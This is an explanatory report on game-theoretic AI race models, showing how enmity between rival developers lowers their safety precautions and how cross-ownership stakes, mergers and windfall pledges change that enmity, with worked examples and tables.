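# Enmity, cross-ownership and shared payoffs between competing AI developers

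## What enmity and shared ownership mean in a race to build AI

Companies and states competing to build advanced artificial intelligence can move faster by taking fewer safety precautions. Researchers study this problem with race models, which are mathematical games in which several teams try to build a powerful technology first and each chooses how many precautions to take. In some of these models, how careful a team is depends partly on how bad it thinks a rival's victory would be. Ownership ties between competitors may therefore matter, because a company that owns part of its rival makes some money when the rival wins.

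Google held 13.4% of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, when Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, and it was selling its own Gemini models to many of the same customers (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*). Suppose that both companies are close to building a system far more powerful than any before it, and that Google could save three months by cutting its safety tests short. If it runs the tests in full, Anthropic may finish first. Would Google's stake in Anthropic affect its decision? Would the effect be greater if Anthropic also owned part of Google, or if the two companies ran a single project?

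Skipping safety precautions can save a developer a lot of time. In the two-company race simulated in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a company advances by 1.0 in each round of safe development and by 1.5 in each round of unsafe development. A company that always skips precautions therefore gets as far in six rounds as a careful one does in nine.

### Capability, safety and enmity

Most of the vocabulary comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In its model, each team has a capability, c, which is how fast it could build the AI if it took no precautions. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI causes no disaster if that team wins. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

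A team with a capability of 0.9 that chooses a safety level of 0.6 scores 0.3. A second team with a capability of 0.7 and a safety level of 0.3 scores 0.4 and wins. The second team is the laggard, meaning the team behind in capability, and it overcame a capability gap (Δ) of 0.2 by accepting a 70% chance of disaster. Only the winner's safety level affects the chance of disaster, so the first team's greater care does not reduce it.

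The subtraction is a drastic simplification because, in the model, each unit of safety reduces a team's speed by exactly one unit. This excludes precautions that don't slow a team down, including any that help it build faster.

Enmity, e, measures how bad a rival's safe victory is for a team. A team's own safe victory is worth 1 to it, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − e. If e = 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e = 1, it finds the rival's success as bad as a disaster. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, give the example of e = 0.4, which means that the team regards a rival's win as 40% as bad as a disaster. A team can have a high e without hating anyone, simply because it has a lot to lose.

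The enmity level e determines how much better it is for a team to win than to lose. If both teams would build with the same safety level s, winning is worth s to a team on average and losing is worth (1 − e)s, a difference of es. A team considering fewer precautions weighs this difference, multiplied by the increase in its chance of winning, against the added risk that it wins and causes a disaster.

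Race models usually predict what teams will choose by finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one for each team, from which no team could gain by changing only its own choice. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that a race might reach one gradually, with one team lowering its safety a little, the others responding by lowering theirs a little, and so on until no team would gain from a further cut. The teams might all prefer an outcome in which everyone is careful, yet each would lose by being careful alone. A game can also have several equilibria, and real teams may misjudge their own position or a rival's, which is one reason to study how people behave in such games.

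In the 2013 model, a disaster reduces every team's payoff to zero, so each team has a selfish reason for some caution. But it ignores the disaster risk that its speed imposes on others, which is called a hazard externality. A stake in a rival gives the owner a reason to care about the rival's profits, but no new reason to care about the public.

### Two sources of enmity

One source of enmity is material, because the loser of the race misses out on profits, market position or power. Bova and colleagues count all of these as possible prizes. In a recent example, Anthropic says in the filing for its share sale that it plans to use AI to build better AI, and warns that its business will lose to rivals if it fails to do so, according to the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. A company can believe this even about competitors it likes and respects.

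The other source is non-material: dislike, distrust, or fear of what the rival would do with the technology. A state may expect a rival state to use powerful AI for domination. A company may think that a competitor's leaders are unfit to hold so much power. Fear that a rival will be careless does not count as enmity, because enmity concerns a rival's *safe* victory, in which its AI works as intended. The model already represents carelessness through the rival's safety level.

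Bova and colleagues study a related problem with the Windfall Clause, a proposed commitment by AI developers to donate much of any extremely large profits to good causes. A developer may dislike the causes, so they include a separate parameter for that dislike, "donation enmity". They note that it depends on how the clause allocates the money. A developer can be unhappy about who makes those decisions even when the allocation is generous.

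The two sources of enmity need different remedies. Suppose that a team's enmity is 0.5, of which 0.3 comes from lost profits and 0.2 from fear of the rival's intentions. Shares in the rival that made up for all the lost profits would still leave an enmity of 0.2. In practice the two parts are probably not independent. A claim on the winner's profits is worth something only if the winner pays, and Bova and colleagues note that a developer with an enormous windfall might gain the power to disrupt legal proceedings and break its promises. An owner that distrusts its rival on this point will value its shares less, so the shares may offset less of the enmity that comes from lost profits.

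Material losses are also limited. If a disaster destroys everything a team has, losing everything to a rival is at most as bad, so these losses cannot raise e above 1. Armstrong and colleagues mention higher values, for teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory, but don't include them in their model. Only hatred or fear could raise enmity that far, and money would do little to reduce it.

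### Ways for rivals to share money and control

Cross-ownership means that one competitor holds equity in another. It is one-way if only one holds equity in the other, and reciprocal if both do. Reciprocal stakes need not be equal. In the well-known case of the carmakers Renault and Nissan, Renault held 44.3% of Nissan and Nissan held 15% of Renault, according to López and Vives (2017) in *Overlapping Ownership, R&D Spillovers, and Antitrust Policy*.

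Under common ownership, the same outside investor, such as a pension fund, holds equity in several competitors, which own no shares in one another. Managers may then hesitate to hurt a company that their own shareholders also own. López and Vives take their account of this from Salop and O'Brien's *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (2000), in which managers consider their shareholders' whole portfolios and give more weight to shareholders with more control over the company.

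Competitors can also set up a joint venture, an entity that they own together for a defined purpose while remaining rivals elsewhere. In a research joint venture, for example, the members share all their findings and avoid doing the same work twice. Shared governance gives rivals a say in one another's decisions, such as when to release a new model, either directly or through a body they set up together. This arrangement need not involve money. In a joint project, several companies or states run a single development effort in place of separate ones. A full merger leaves one company with one set of owners and one management.

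These arrangements range roughly from pooling the least money and control to pooling the most. Each can change the parties' payoffs, their control over decisions, or their attitudes to each other. The table shows what each arrangement does by its own terms.

| Arrangement | Changes payoffs | Changes control | Changes attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way cross-ownership | Yes, for the owner | Only with votes or other rights | Not by itself |
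| Reciprocal cross-ownership | Yes, for both | Only with votes or other rights | Possibly |
| Common ownership | Yes, for the shared investor | Through the investor's votes, if any | Not by itself |
| Joint venture | Yes, within its purpose | Yes, within its purpose | Possibly, through joint work |
| Shared governance | Not by itself | Yes | Possibly, if checks reduce distrust |
| Joint project | Yes, if members share the gains | Yes, over the project | Possibly |
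| Full merger | Yes, completely | Yes, completely | Not by itself; old loyalties can survive |

The order is loose because a claim on a company's profits can be separated from control over its decisions. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its share sale, describes two classes of stock that do this. Class N shares carry a claim on profits but no vote. Business partners hold most of them, and Google's entire stake is in this class. An entity belonging to the co-founders holds the single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters but no claim on profits. Google's stake therefore gives it a reason to mind an Anthropic victory less, but no vote on Anthropic's precautions. The stake gives Anthropic's founders no corresponding reason to welcome a Google victory, so if it makes anyone more careful, it should be Google.

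Competition authorities already make a similar distinction. The US Department of Justice's *Guideline 11*, on partial ownership, separates an owner's influence over a rival from the owner's own incentive to compete. The incentive can weaken even if the owner has no influence. For example, a company may drop a new product feature because it would take business from a rival in which the company has invested. The guideline adds that non-voting stakes sometimes bring influence too, such as a chance to delay a rival's plans.

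It also describes how part-ownership gives access to a rival's confidential information. Such access might build trust between two AI developers, since each could see what the other was doing. But a part-owner can use what it learns to get ahead of its rival, and the tie then increases distrust.

Attitudes are the hardest of the three to change by contract. Armstrong and colleagues propose lowering enmity by building trust, sharing technologies or discoveries, merging into joint projects and agreeing on common aims. In their model, however, enmity is a fixed number chosen by the modeller, so the model does not show that a joint project would reduce it. Joint projects and mergers also leave fewer teams in the race, which might explain any gain in safety even if enmity among the remaining teams is as high as before.

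### From a tie to a safer choice

The argument for using ownership ties to make a race safer is that a tie changes a team's payoffs in a way that lowers its effective enmity, and a team with lower effective enmity chooses a higher safety level. Effective enmity is the enmity that governs a team's choices once ownership stakes or other sharing have changed its payoffs.

Company filings and share terms record who is entitled to whose profits, so they are evidence on whether a tie between companies changes their payoffs. They are weaker evidence about the people who set the precautions, because the head of a research team may own shares only in her own company and may earn a bonus for beating a rival in which that company has invested. Studies of airlines, banks and other industries with overlapping owners can help, because they test whether managers act on shared financial interests.

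Researchers can use formal models to calculate how far a stake of a given size should lower the material part of enmity. In the economic model of López and Vives, a manager maximises the company's own profit plus λ times the profits of its rivals, where λ is 0 for independent companies and 1 for a full merger. The nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth called this weight a coefficient of "effective sympathy". It is nearly the opposite of enmity, except that λ covers only profits, while enmity also includes fear and dislike. Experiments in which people can give up their own money to make a rival worse off provide better evidence about fear and dislike.

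Race models also bear on the claim that lower enmity makes teams safer, but they assume part of the answer. In these models, precautions slow a team down, so a team that cares less about winning has less reason to cut them. A real company that cares less about winning might also spend less on safety staff. Experiments can test the behaviour directly, either with human players, as in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), or with language models playing the companies, as in *Humans Are More Diverse*. The rules of these games affect how well their findings apply to real AI development. In the *Humans Are More Diverse* game, a careless winner may lose everything it earned, but the company that finishes behind keeps its earnings, so no company has to fear a disaster caused by its rival.

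Projects shared by rival states and agreements between companies provide a different kind of evidence, because they can affect safety even if enmity stays the same. A rival with a veto can insist on more tests however much it dislikes its partner, but the need for its consent can also prevent a project from starting. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), a mathematical study of AI systems that serve several parties, considers two nations deciding whether to own one powerful system together. If they cannot agree on the system's policy, each may prefer to build its own, and the race resumes even if they could have agreed on how to divide the gains.

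## How enmity lowers safety in the basic race model

The simple race model that Armstrong and colleagues wrote in 2013 and published in *AI & Society* in 2016 allows any number of teams, n. Each team's capability, c, is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. As described earlier, the team with the highest score, c − s, wins, and each team's payoff is 1 for its own safe victory, 1 − e for a rival's safe victory and 0 for a disaster.

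The maximum μ determines how much skill matters compared with taking risks. A team can gain at most one point by dropping all its precautions. If μ is 10, two teams differ in skill by more than three points on average, so dropping precautions rarely changes who wins. If μ is close to 0, the teams are almost equally skilled, the less careful one nearly always wins, and in equilibrium every team takes almost no precautions. The examples below have two teams and μ = 1 unless noted otherwise.

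The equilibrium also depends on what the teams know about each other, and Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for three cases.

### When no team knows its capability

Armstrong and colleagues thought that the case where teams don't know their own capability was close to the real situation in 2013. Research groups knew what money and knowledge they had, but not how hard AI would be to build.

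Because nothing distinguishes the teams, they all choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. We can find s by considering a team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, because it now beats any top rival that was less than ε ahead. As the previous section showed, winning is worth es more than losing, so the cut gains the team ε × es/μ on average.

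The cost comes from the races that the team would have won anyway. It wins those with probability 1/n, and in each of them it now runs an extra risk ε of causing a disaster, so the cut costs it ε/n. The team has no reason to change its safety level when the gain equals the cost:

es/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en).

If the formula gives a number above 1, every team chooses full safety, since s cannot exceed 1.

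Suppose that e = 1 and both teams have a safety level of 0.8. A team that cuts its safety by 0.01 gains 0.008 and loses 0.005, so it makes the cut. Its rival does the same, and they continue until both reach 0.5, where the gain and the loss are equal. The chance of disaster is then 50%. If e = 0.5, a team gains no more than it loses from a small cut, even at full safety, so neither team makes one and the risk is zero.

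Higher enmity increases what a team gains by cutting safety but doesn't change what it loses. The number of teams affects only the loss. With five teams and e = 0.5, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, because it expects to win only one race in five and so seldom suffers from its own safety cuts.

### When every capability is public

When the teams know one another's capabilities, the result depends on the gap Δ between the leader and the laggard. If the leader chooses a safety level s, the laggard can win only with a safety level just below s − Δ. That is also what winning would be worth to it on average. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. It therefore undercuts the leader only if

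s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader wants as much safety as possible without losing, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or full safety if Δ ≥ e.

With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. If the leader chose 0.6, the laggard could win with a safety level of almost 0.4, which is better for the laggard than the 0.3 it would get by losing. When the leader chooses 0.4, the laggard would get 0.2 whether it won or lost, so it has no reason to cut safety further.

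The e in this formula is the laggard's enmity. The leader's own enmity has no effect, because the laggard could win only by being less careful, so even a leader that does not mind who wins would rather win itself. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, so their model does not show whose enmity matters. If the leader has an enmity of 0 and the laggard an enmity of 1, a gap of 0.2 leads the leader to choose a safety level of only 0.2. If the two enmities are swapped, the leader can choose full safety. An ownership stake that reduced only the leader's enmity would therefore not increase safety in this model.

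The model's other equilibria in this case are worse. With the same gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5 on both sides, the leader could choose a safety level of 0.2 and the laggard 0. The leader would lose if it raised its safety, and the laggard has no precautions left to drop, so neither can gain by changing its choice. In equilibrium, the leader's safety can be anywhere between Δ and Δ/e, with the laggard's exactly Δ lower.

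These equilibria are doubtful because the laggard chooses a safety level at which it would be worse off winning than losing. If the leader slipped and finished second, a laggard with no precautions would cause a certain disaster, when it could have had half the value of a safe victory by the leader. Such a choice is weakly dominated, meaning that another is never worse and sometimes better. If the laggard avoids weakly dominated choices, the leader can raise its safety to Δ/e without risking a loss, and the published result is the only equilibrium left.

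A similar problem arises in price competition between two firms that sell the same product at different costs. The expected outcome is that the lower-cost firm charges its rival's cost and serves the whole market. A lower price can also be an equilibrium, but only if the higher-cost firm offers to sell at a loss, confident that nobody will buy. Kartik (2010), in *A Note on Undominated Bertrand Equilibria*, proved that only the expected outcome remains when firms avoid weakly dominated prices. A second argument applies to the race itself. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the model, so that the team with the lower score sometimes wins. They found a single equilibrium for any amount of luck. As luck shrinks to zero, the leader's safety approaches Δ/e and the laggard's (1 − e)Δ/e.

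The overall risk of disaster depends on how often the teams are close together. For two teams and μ = 1, small gaps are more common than large ones, with a gap Δ having probability density 2(1 − Δ). Weighting the disaster risk, 1 − Δ/e, by this density and integrating over gaps smaller than e gives a total risk of e − e²/3, which is 67% at e = 1, 42% at e = 0.5 and 23% at e = 0.25.

### When each team knows only its own capability

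In the remaining case, a team knows its own capability, x, but has to guess its rivals'. Armstrong and colleagues again weigh the gain from a small cut in safety against the added risk of disaster, and find that the team chooses s = x/(1 + e(n − 1)), capped at 1. For two teams this is x/(1 + e). More capable teams are more careful because they are more likely to win anyway, and so to face the consequences of their own cuts. The most capable team always wins, so the danger comes from races in which even the winner has low capability.

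The better of two teams has an average capability of 2/3, so the disaster risk is 1 − 2/(3(1 + e)). The table compares this with the other two cases.

| Enmity (two teams, μ = 1) | No capability known | Only own capability known | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 47% | 23% |
| Approaching 0 | 0% | 33% | 0% |

When capabilities are private, the chance of disaster is still one in three even if the teams barely care who wins. As enmity e approaches 0, each team chooses a safety level equal to its own capability, so all the scores are close to zero. If a team with a capability of 0.6 raises its safety from 0.6 to 0.7, its score falls to about −0.1, and it loses to weaker teams that it would otherwise have beaten, all of which are less careful, with safety levels below 0.6.

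When e is exactly 0, there is a second equilibrium in which every team chooses full safety. No team minds losing to a rival that is certain to be safe, so none has a reason to cut safety. Any enmity removes this equilibrium, because a team whose capability is below e then gains by cutting safety slightly. Removing enmity entirely would make a safe outcome possible in a secretive race, but each team would also have to believe that its rivals were being careful.

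Armstrong and colleagues also pointed out that the teams are safest when they know nothing about capabilities. Whether private or public capabilities are the next safest depends on e and μ. At μ = 1 and e = 0.5, publishing capabilities lowers the risk from 56% to 42%. At μ = 2, with the same enmity, it raises the risk from 19% to 23%. A private race is dangerous when both teams are weak, and a public one when they are close in capability. With a larger μ, it is rare for both teams to be weak but less rare for them to be close. An ownership tie that gives one developer access to another's confidential information may therefore alter the risk even if it leaves enmity unchanged.

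### The authors' remedies

Armstrong and colleagues assume, rather than show, that trust, shared technology, joint projects and mergers would lower enmity. Their formulas can still show what else these measures might do.

Sharing technology is the most awkward of these measures because it can help the laggard catch up. Suppose it halves the capability gap from 0.2 to 0.1 and lowers the laggard's enmity from 0.5 to 0.4. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety falls from 0.4 to 0.25. The laggard's enmity would have to halve, to 0.25, to keep the leader's safety at 0.4.

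Mergers usually lower the disaster risk, whatever their effect on enmity, because they reduce the number of teams. With five teams, public capabilities and e = 1, the risk is 83%. Merging them into two teams lowers it to 67%, as does keeping five teams and halving their enmity. The merger figure assumes that the merged teams' capabilities are drawn from the same range as before. Mergers can raise the risk when capabilities are private and μ is large. With e = 0.5 and μ = 4, the risk is 4.0% with five teams and 4.7% with two, because five teams are less likely than two to all be weak.

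Armstrong and colleagues also suggest that teams on better terms could agree to abandon the equilibrium and all take more precautions. Lower enmity makes such an agreement more attractive and less tempting to break. If the gap Δ is 0.1, enmity e is 0.5 and capabilities are public, the leader gets 0.2 and the laggard 0.1. Agreeing on full safety would give them 1 and 0.5, so both gain. If e = 1, the laggard gets nothing from a safe victory by the leader and has no reason to sign. The model contains no way to enforce the agreement, and under full safety a laggard whose enmity exceeds Δ would gain by breaking it.

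Armstrong and colleagues advise teams to keep their capabilities secret when enmity or μ is high, but they note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

### How the result depends on the assumptions

Each team in the model chooses its safety level once, whereas real developers can speed up or slow down as they learn more. A commenter in *AI arms race*, an online discussion in which Armstrong took part, objected that a laboratory might become much more careful if its leaders came to believe its current work was dangerous. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) classes the model as static because teams choose only once. In the paper's own model, two firms can change speed at any time, and the threat of a future race can give both a reason to hold back now. Restraint is possible in that model only if the risk of disaster is high enough.

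The model's results also depend on its rule that the highest score always wins. A 2018 post on the forum LessWrong, *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, describes how, when two teams are level, a tiny cut in safety turns a likely defeat into a certain victory, so the cut is always worth making. If luck also affects who wins, a tiny cut improves a team's chances only slightly. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, in *Information in risky technology races*, conclude that if progress were moderately uncertain, even equally matched teams would avoid a dangerous race. The figures in the table are therefore probably too high for a technology whose development is hard to predict. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because a team with more to lose from a rival's victory still gains more from any given increase in its chance of winning.

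Another assumption is that a disaster is equally bad for everyone. Bova and colleagues suggest that this could be true of companies even if the disaster were not existential, for example if it led governments to ban the technology completely. But a smaller accident might ruin only the company responsible. A losing team would then get at least 1 − e whatever happened to the winner, and a laggard that expected exactly 1 − e from losing would undercut the leader only if s − Δ were greater than that. With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader could choose a safety level of 0.7 instead of 0.4. The shared disaster makes the race more dangerous here because a careless leader also endangers the laggard, which therefore has less to lose by taking over.

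The scale of the payoffs has caused some confusion. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow a catastrophe to cost more than a safe victory is worth, and they present this as a departure from earlier work. The 2013 model can already represent such a catastrophe, because e is a ratio:

e = (value of own win − value of rival's win) / (value of own win − value of disaster).

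If a state values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's at 0 and a disaster at −3, its enmity is 1/4. If it considered a disaster no worse than the rival's victory, its enmity would be 1. Enmity can therefore fall either because a team minds a rival's victory less or because it fears a disaster more. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of disaster is already growing, and cite opinion polls and public statements by experts. Money from a rival's success can lower enmity only by making a team mind the rival's victory less.

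An enmity of 1 is also hard to believe for most pairs of states. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) makes this assumption in its own model but then criticises it, because states would probably rather lose to other humans than be destroyed by AI. The same passage warns that a milder defeat could make states more tempted to break an agreement not to race, because a state that broke it and lost the race would have less to fear. This can happen when the agreement leaves a state better off than defeat would. Armstrong and colleagues leave that possibility out, since in their model somebody always wins.

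They also leave out enmities above 1, but the case of public capabilities is easy to extend to them. A laggard that would prefer a disaster to the leader's victory will drop all its precautions to stop the leader, but it can do no more than that. The leader can still win with a safety level of Δ, as it does when e = 1. Lowering the laggard's enmity from 1.5 to 1.1 would therefore make the race no safer. If two rivals hate or fear each other that much, sharing profits helps only if it brings enmity below 1.

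Finally, every team in the model knows exactly how risky each safety level is. In reality, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out, even people trying to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe. Such disagreements can lower safety as much as enmity does. Suppose the gap is 0.2, enmity is 0.5, and the laggard overestimates the safety of its own AI by 0.05. Winning now looks better to the laggard than it should, so it undercuts the leader at any safety level above (0.2 − 0.05)/0.5 = 0.3. The leader has to reduce its safety from 0.4 to 0.3, even though enmity hasn't changed. With an enmity of 0.25, the same mistake would reduce it from 0.8 to 0.6.

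## What ownership stakes do to enmity in the same model

Armstrong and colleagues left ownership stakes out of their race model, but adding them takes a little algebra. The calculations below for reciprocal stakes, one-way stakes and dislike are a new extension of the model rather than published results.

A rival's safe victory is still worth 1 − e to a team, so the teams compete only for the remaining e, the winner's private prize. Suppose for now that this prize is entirely money, so that shares can divide it.

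### Reciprocal stakes

If each of two teams is entitled to a share α of the other's private prize, the winner gives αe to the loser. Winning is then worth 1 − αe and losing is worth 1 − e + αe, so the difference shrinks from e to e(1 − 2α).

To turn this difference into an enmity, we have to divide it by the value of winning, because the model's scale sets a team's own safe victory at 1:

effective enmity = e(1 − 2α)/(1 − αe).

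Dividing the prize makes ownership stakes less effective than they first appear, because a winner that has to share it has less to lose from a disaster and so less reason to be careful.

For example, if two teams have an enmity of 1, a capability gap of 0.2 and claims of 25% on each other's prizes, winning is worth 0.75 and losing 0.25, so effective enmity is 0.5/0.75, or about 0.67. If capabilities are public, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.2/0.67 = 0.3, compared with 0.2 without the stakes. The laggard then gets 0.075 whether it lets the leader win (0.3 × 0.25) or overtakes it with a safety level of 0.1 (0.1 × 0.75).

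The table gives the chance of disaster for two teams with e = 1 and μ = 1 in each of the model's three information cases.

| Share of the other's prize | Effective enmity | All capabilities public | Only own capability known | No capability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 67% | 67% | 50% |
| 10% | 0.89 | 63% | 65% | 44% |
| 25% | 0.67 | 52% | 60% | 25% |
| 40% | 0.33 | 30% | 50% | 0% |
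| 50% | 0.00 | 0% | 33% or 0% | 0% |

Small stakes reduce the risk only slightly. When capabilities are public, the first percentage point of ownership lowers the risk by about 0.3 points, while the last one, from 49% to 50%, lowers it by almost 4. This is partly because effective enmity falls faster as α grows, and partly because the leader's safety is Δ/e, so a given cut in enmity adds more safety when enmity is already low. For example, cutting enmity from 1 to 0.9 raises the leader's safety by a ninth, while cutting it from 0.3 to 0.2 raises it by half.

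When each team knows only its own capability, even an equal split may leave a one-in-three chance of disaster, because the dangerous equilibrium described earlier is still possible.

Doubts about payment weaken a swap just as a smaller stake would. If the teams swap 40% of their prizes but think there is only a 50% chance that the winner will pay, the swap has the same effect as one of 20%. With public capabilities, this doubt raises the risk from 30% to 56%.

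The table applies to a contract that divides the prize directly. Swapping ordinary shares reduces enmity less, because part of the money the winner pays out comes back to it through its stake in the loser. Suppose each company owns half of the other and one of them wins a prize of 1. The loser's stake in the winner raises the loser's value, and the winner owns half of that value. Once all these claims are settled, the winner's outside shareholders have two-thirds of the prize and the loser's have one-third. If the managers act for those outside shareholders, effective enmity is 0.5 rather than 0, and the risk with public capabilities is 42%. The difference is smaller at smaller stakes. Swapping 25% of ordinary shares gives a risk of 56%, compared with 52% under a direct contract, and at 10% the two figures are almost the same.

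With more than two teams, each rival's claim on the winner has to be smaller. If each of n teams holds a share α of every other team's private prize, effective enmity is

e(1 − nα)/(1 − (n − 1)αe),

which reaches zero at α = 1/n. Five teams would each have to hold 20% of every rival's prize, and so keep only 20% of their own. If they held 10% of each instead, rivals would have a claim on 40% of any winner's prize, yet at e = 1 the risk would fall only from 83% to 80%. Two teams that give up the same 40% lower their risk to 30%. The difference arises because a laggard considers its own share of the winner's prize, and the other losers' shares are no use to it.

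In this model, a leader often gains by sharing a prize that it expects to win. With e = 1, a gap of 0.2 and public capabilities, a leader without stakes has a 20% chance of keeping everything and an 80% chance of causing a disaster. If it swaps 44% of its prize for 44% of the laggard's, it can choose full safety and be certain of keeping 56%. The laggard gets 44% instead of nothing. Swapping more than 44% would only move money from the leader to the laggard, since the race is already safe at that point.

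### One-way stakes

Now suppose only one company (the holder) owns shares in the other (the issuer). The holder still gets 1 if it wins, and it gets 1 − e + αe if the issuer wins, so its effective enmity is e(1 − α).

The issuer gets 1 − αe if it wins, because it owes part of its prize to the holder, and 1 − e if it loses. Its effective enmity is e(1 − α)/(1 − αe). At e = 1 this equals 1 whatever the size of the stake, because the issuer has less to gain from winning but also less to lose from a disaster, and the two effects cancel. At e = 0.5, a 25% stake lowers the holder's enmity to 0.375 and the issuer's to 0.43.

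With public capabilities, the laggard's enmity determines the leader's safety, so at e = 1 a one-way stake raises the leader's safety only if the laggard holds it. With a 25% stake and a gap of 0.2, the leader's safety rises from 0.2 to 0.27 if the laggard holds the stake and stays at 0.2 if the leader does. If the two companies are equally likely to be ahead, the average risk is 61%, compared with 67% without a stake and 52% if each company has a claim to 25% of the other's prize. A stake the size of Google's 13.4% of Anthropic would lower the risk from 67% to 62% if the holder were always behind, and would not lower it if the holder were always ahead.

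This assumes that the purchase does not change either company's capability, but a company that sells new shares to its rival can spend the money on computing power. If the leader buys shares in the laggard and the gap shrinks from 0.2 to 0.15 as a result, the leader's safety at e = 1 falls from 0.2 to 0.15. If the laggard buys 25% of the leader and the gap widens to 0.25, the leader's safety rises to 0.33.

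One-way stakes work better when neither company knows its capability. At e = 1 and μ = 1, both companies would choose a safety level of 0.5 without a stake. If one of them buys 25% of the other, the holder's safety level rises to 0.62 and the issuer's to 0.57, although the issuer's enmity hasn't changed. The holder's extra care slows it down, so the issuer is more likely to win and has more to lose from cutting its own precautions. The chance of disaster falls from 50% to 41%.

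A third company that owns no shares in the leader can undo much of the benefit. With public capabilities, the leader has to choose a safety level low enough to deter every rival. Suppose e = 1 and a laggard 0.2 behind the leader owns half of the leader's shares. If these were the only two companies, the leader could raise its safety from 0.2 to 0.4. But a third company that is 0.25 behind and owns no shares in the leader would overtake it at any safety level above 0.25.

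### Enmity that money cannot remove

Equity can offset only the part of enmity that comes from lost money. Let m be that part and d the part that comes from dislike or fear, so that e = m + d. With reciprocal claims on a share α of the money, winning is worth 1 − αm and losing is worth 1 − m − d + αm. Effective enmity is then

(m(1 − 2α) + d)/(1 − αm).

If m and d are both 0.5, an equal split of the money makes winning worth 0.75 and losing worth 0.25. Effective enmity is then 0.67, the same as after a 25% swap between teams that care only about money. It is higher than d because the winner has given away part of its prize but dislikes its rival as much as before.

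The next table shows the result of an equal split for different mixtures of money and dislike. Every row assumes a total enmity of 1, two teams, μ = 1 and public capabilities, and has a risk of 67% without sharing.

| Money (m) | Dislike (d) | Effective enmity after an equal split | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 35% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 52% |
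| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 61% |
| 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 67% |

Even a little dislike changes the result a lot, because it keeps enmity above the low levels where further reductions help most. If total enmity is above 1, an equal split may achieve nothing. With m = 0.8 and d = 0.6, for example, an equal split lowers enmity from 1.4 to 1, but the leader's safety in a public race is the same at both levels.

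The formula treats d as fixed, so it can't be used to predict how owning part of a rival would change d. Ownership might make a company's leaders less hostile, or it might lead to quarrels about money. The formula also doesn't give the size of d for any real pair of companies or states. If states mostly fear how a rival would use its power, they are near the bottom of the table, and sharing profits would help them very little.

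### Donating the winnings instead

Bova and colleagues add a different kind of sharing to the same race model. Under their Windfall Clause, the winner donates a share τ of its prize, which multiplies the enmity between the teams by (1 − τ)/(1 − τe_wc), where e_wc is donation enmity, measured on the same scale as e. For example, pledging half the prize with a donation enmity of 0.4 multiplies enmity by 0.625. If donation enmity is exactly half of e, their formula becomes the one for reciprocal stakes above, with α = τ/2, so pledging the whole prize has the same effect as an equal split. But they assume that the whole prize is divisible, even if it consists of market share or economic power. A full pledge therefore removes all enmity in their model, including any that comes from fear of the rival, although a real winner that donated its profits might keep its power.

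They found that teams often gain by joining. With two teams, μ = 2 and e = 0.5, pledging the whole prize in advance raises each team's average payoff if its donation enmity is at most about 0.4. The clause becomes more attractive as the race becomes more dangerous, because the teams then have more risk to remove. If capabilities are already public and donation enmity is not too high, the leader does best with the smallest pledge that allows full safety, for the same reason that the leader in the earlier example gains by swapping 44% of its prize. These results depend on every competitor signing, since the clause has no effect until all of them have, and on the winner keeping its promise.

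### Who decides how careful to be

So far each team has been a single decision-maker that receives all of the team's payoffs. In a real company, the people who choose the precautions may receive little or none of the gain from a stake.

A stake can change the holder's own behaviour even if it carries no votes. Votes matter for the issuer's behaviour, because managers whom the holder can influence may start to consider the holder's profits too.

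Economists usually model this with the λ described earlier, the weight that managers give to a rival's profits. Salop and O'Brien calculate it as

λ = (sum of each shareholder's control × share of the rival)/(sum of each shareholder's control × share of the company).

Control here means influence over the managers, which can differ from a shareholder's financial stake. If λ applies to the whole private prize, effective enmity is e(1 − λ).

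Suppose a founder owns 80% of an issuer and none of its rival, while the rival owns the other 20% of the issuer. If the rival's shares carry no votes, the founder has all the control, and λ is 0. If control matches ownership, the founder still adds nothing to the numerator, but the rival adds 0.2 × 1 because it has a full claim on its own profits. The denominator is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so λ is 0.29. At e = 1, the issuer's effective enmity falls to 0.71. Votes can therefore make a one-way stake affect both companies, although they also give the rival a chance to interfere with the issuer in other ways.

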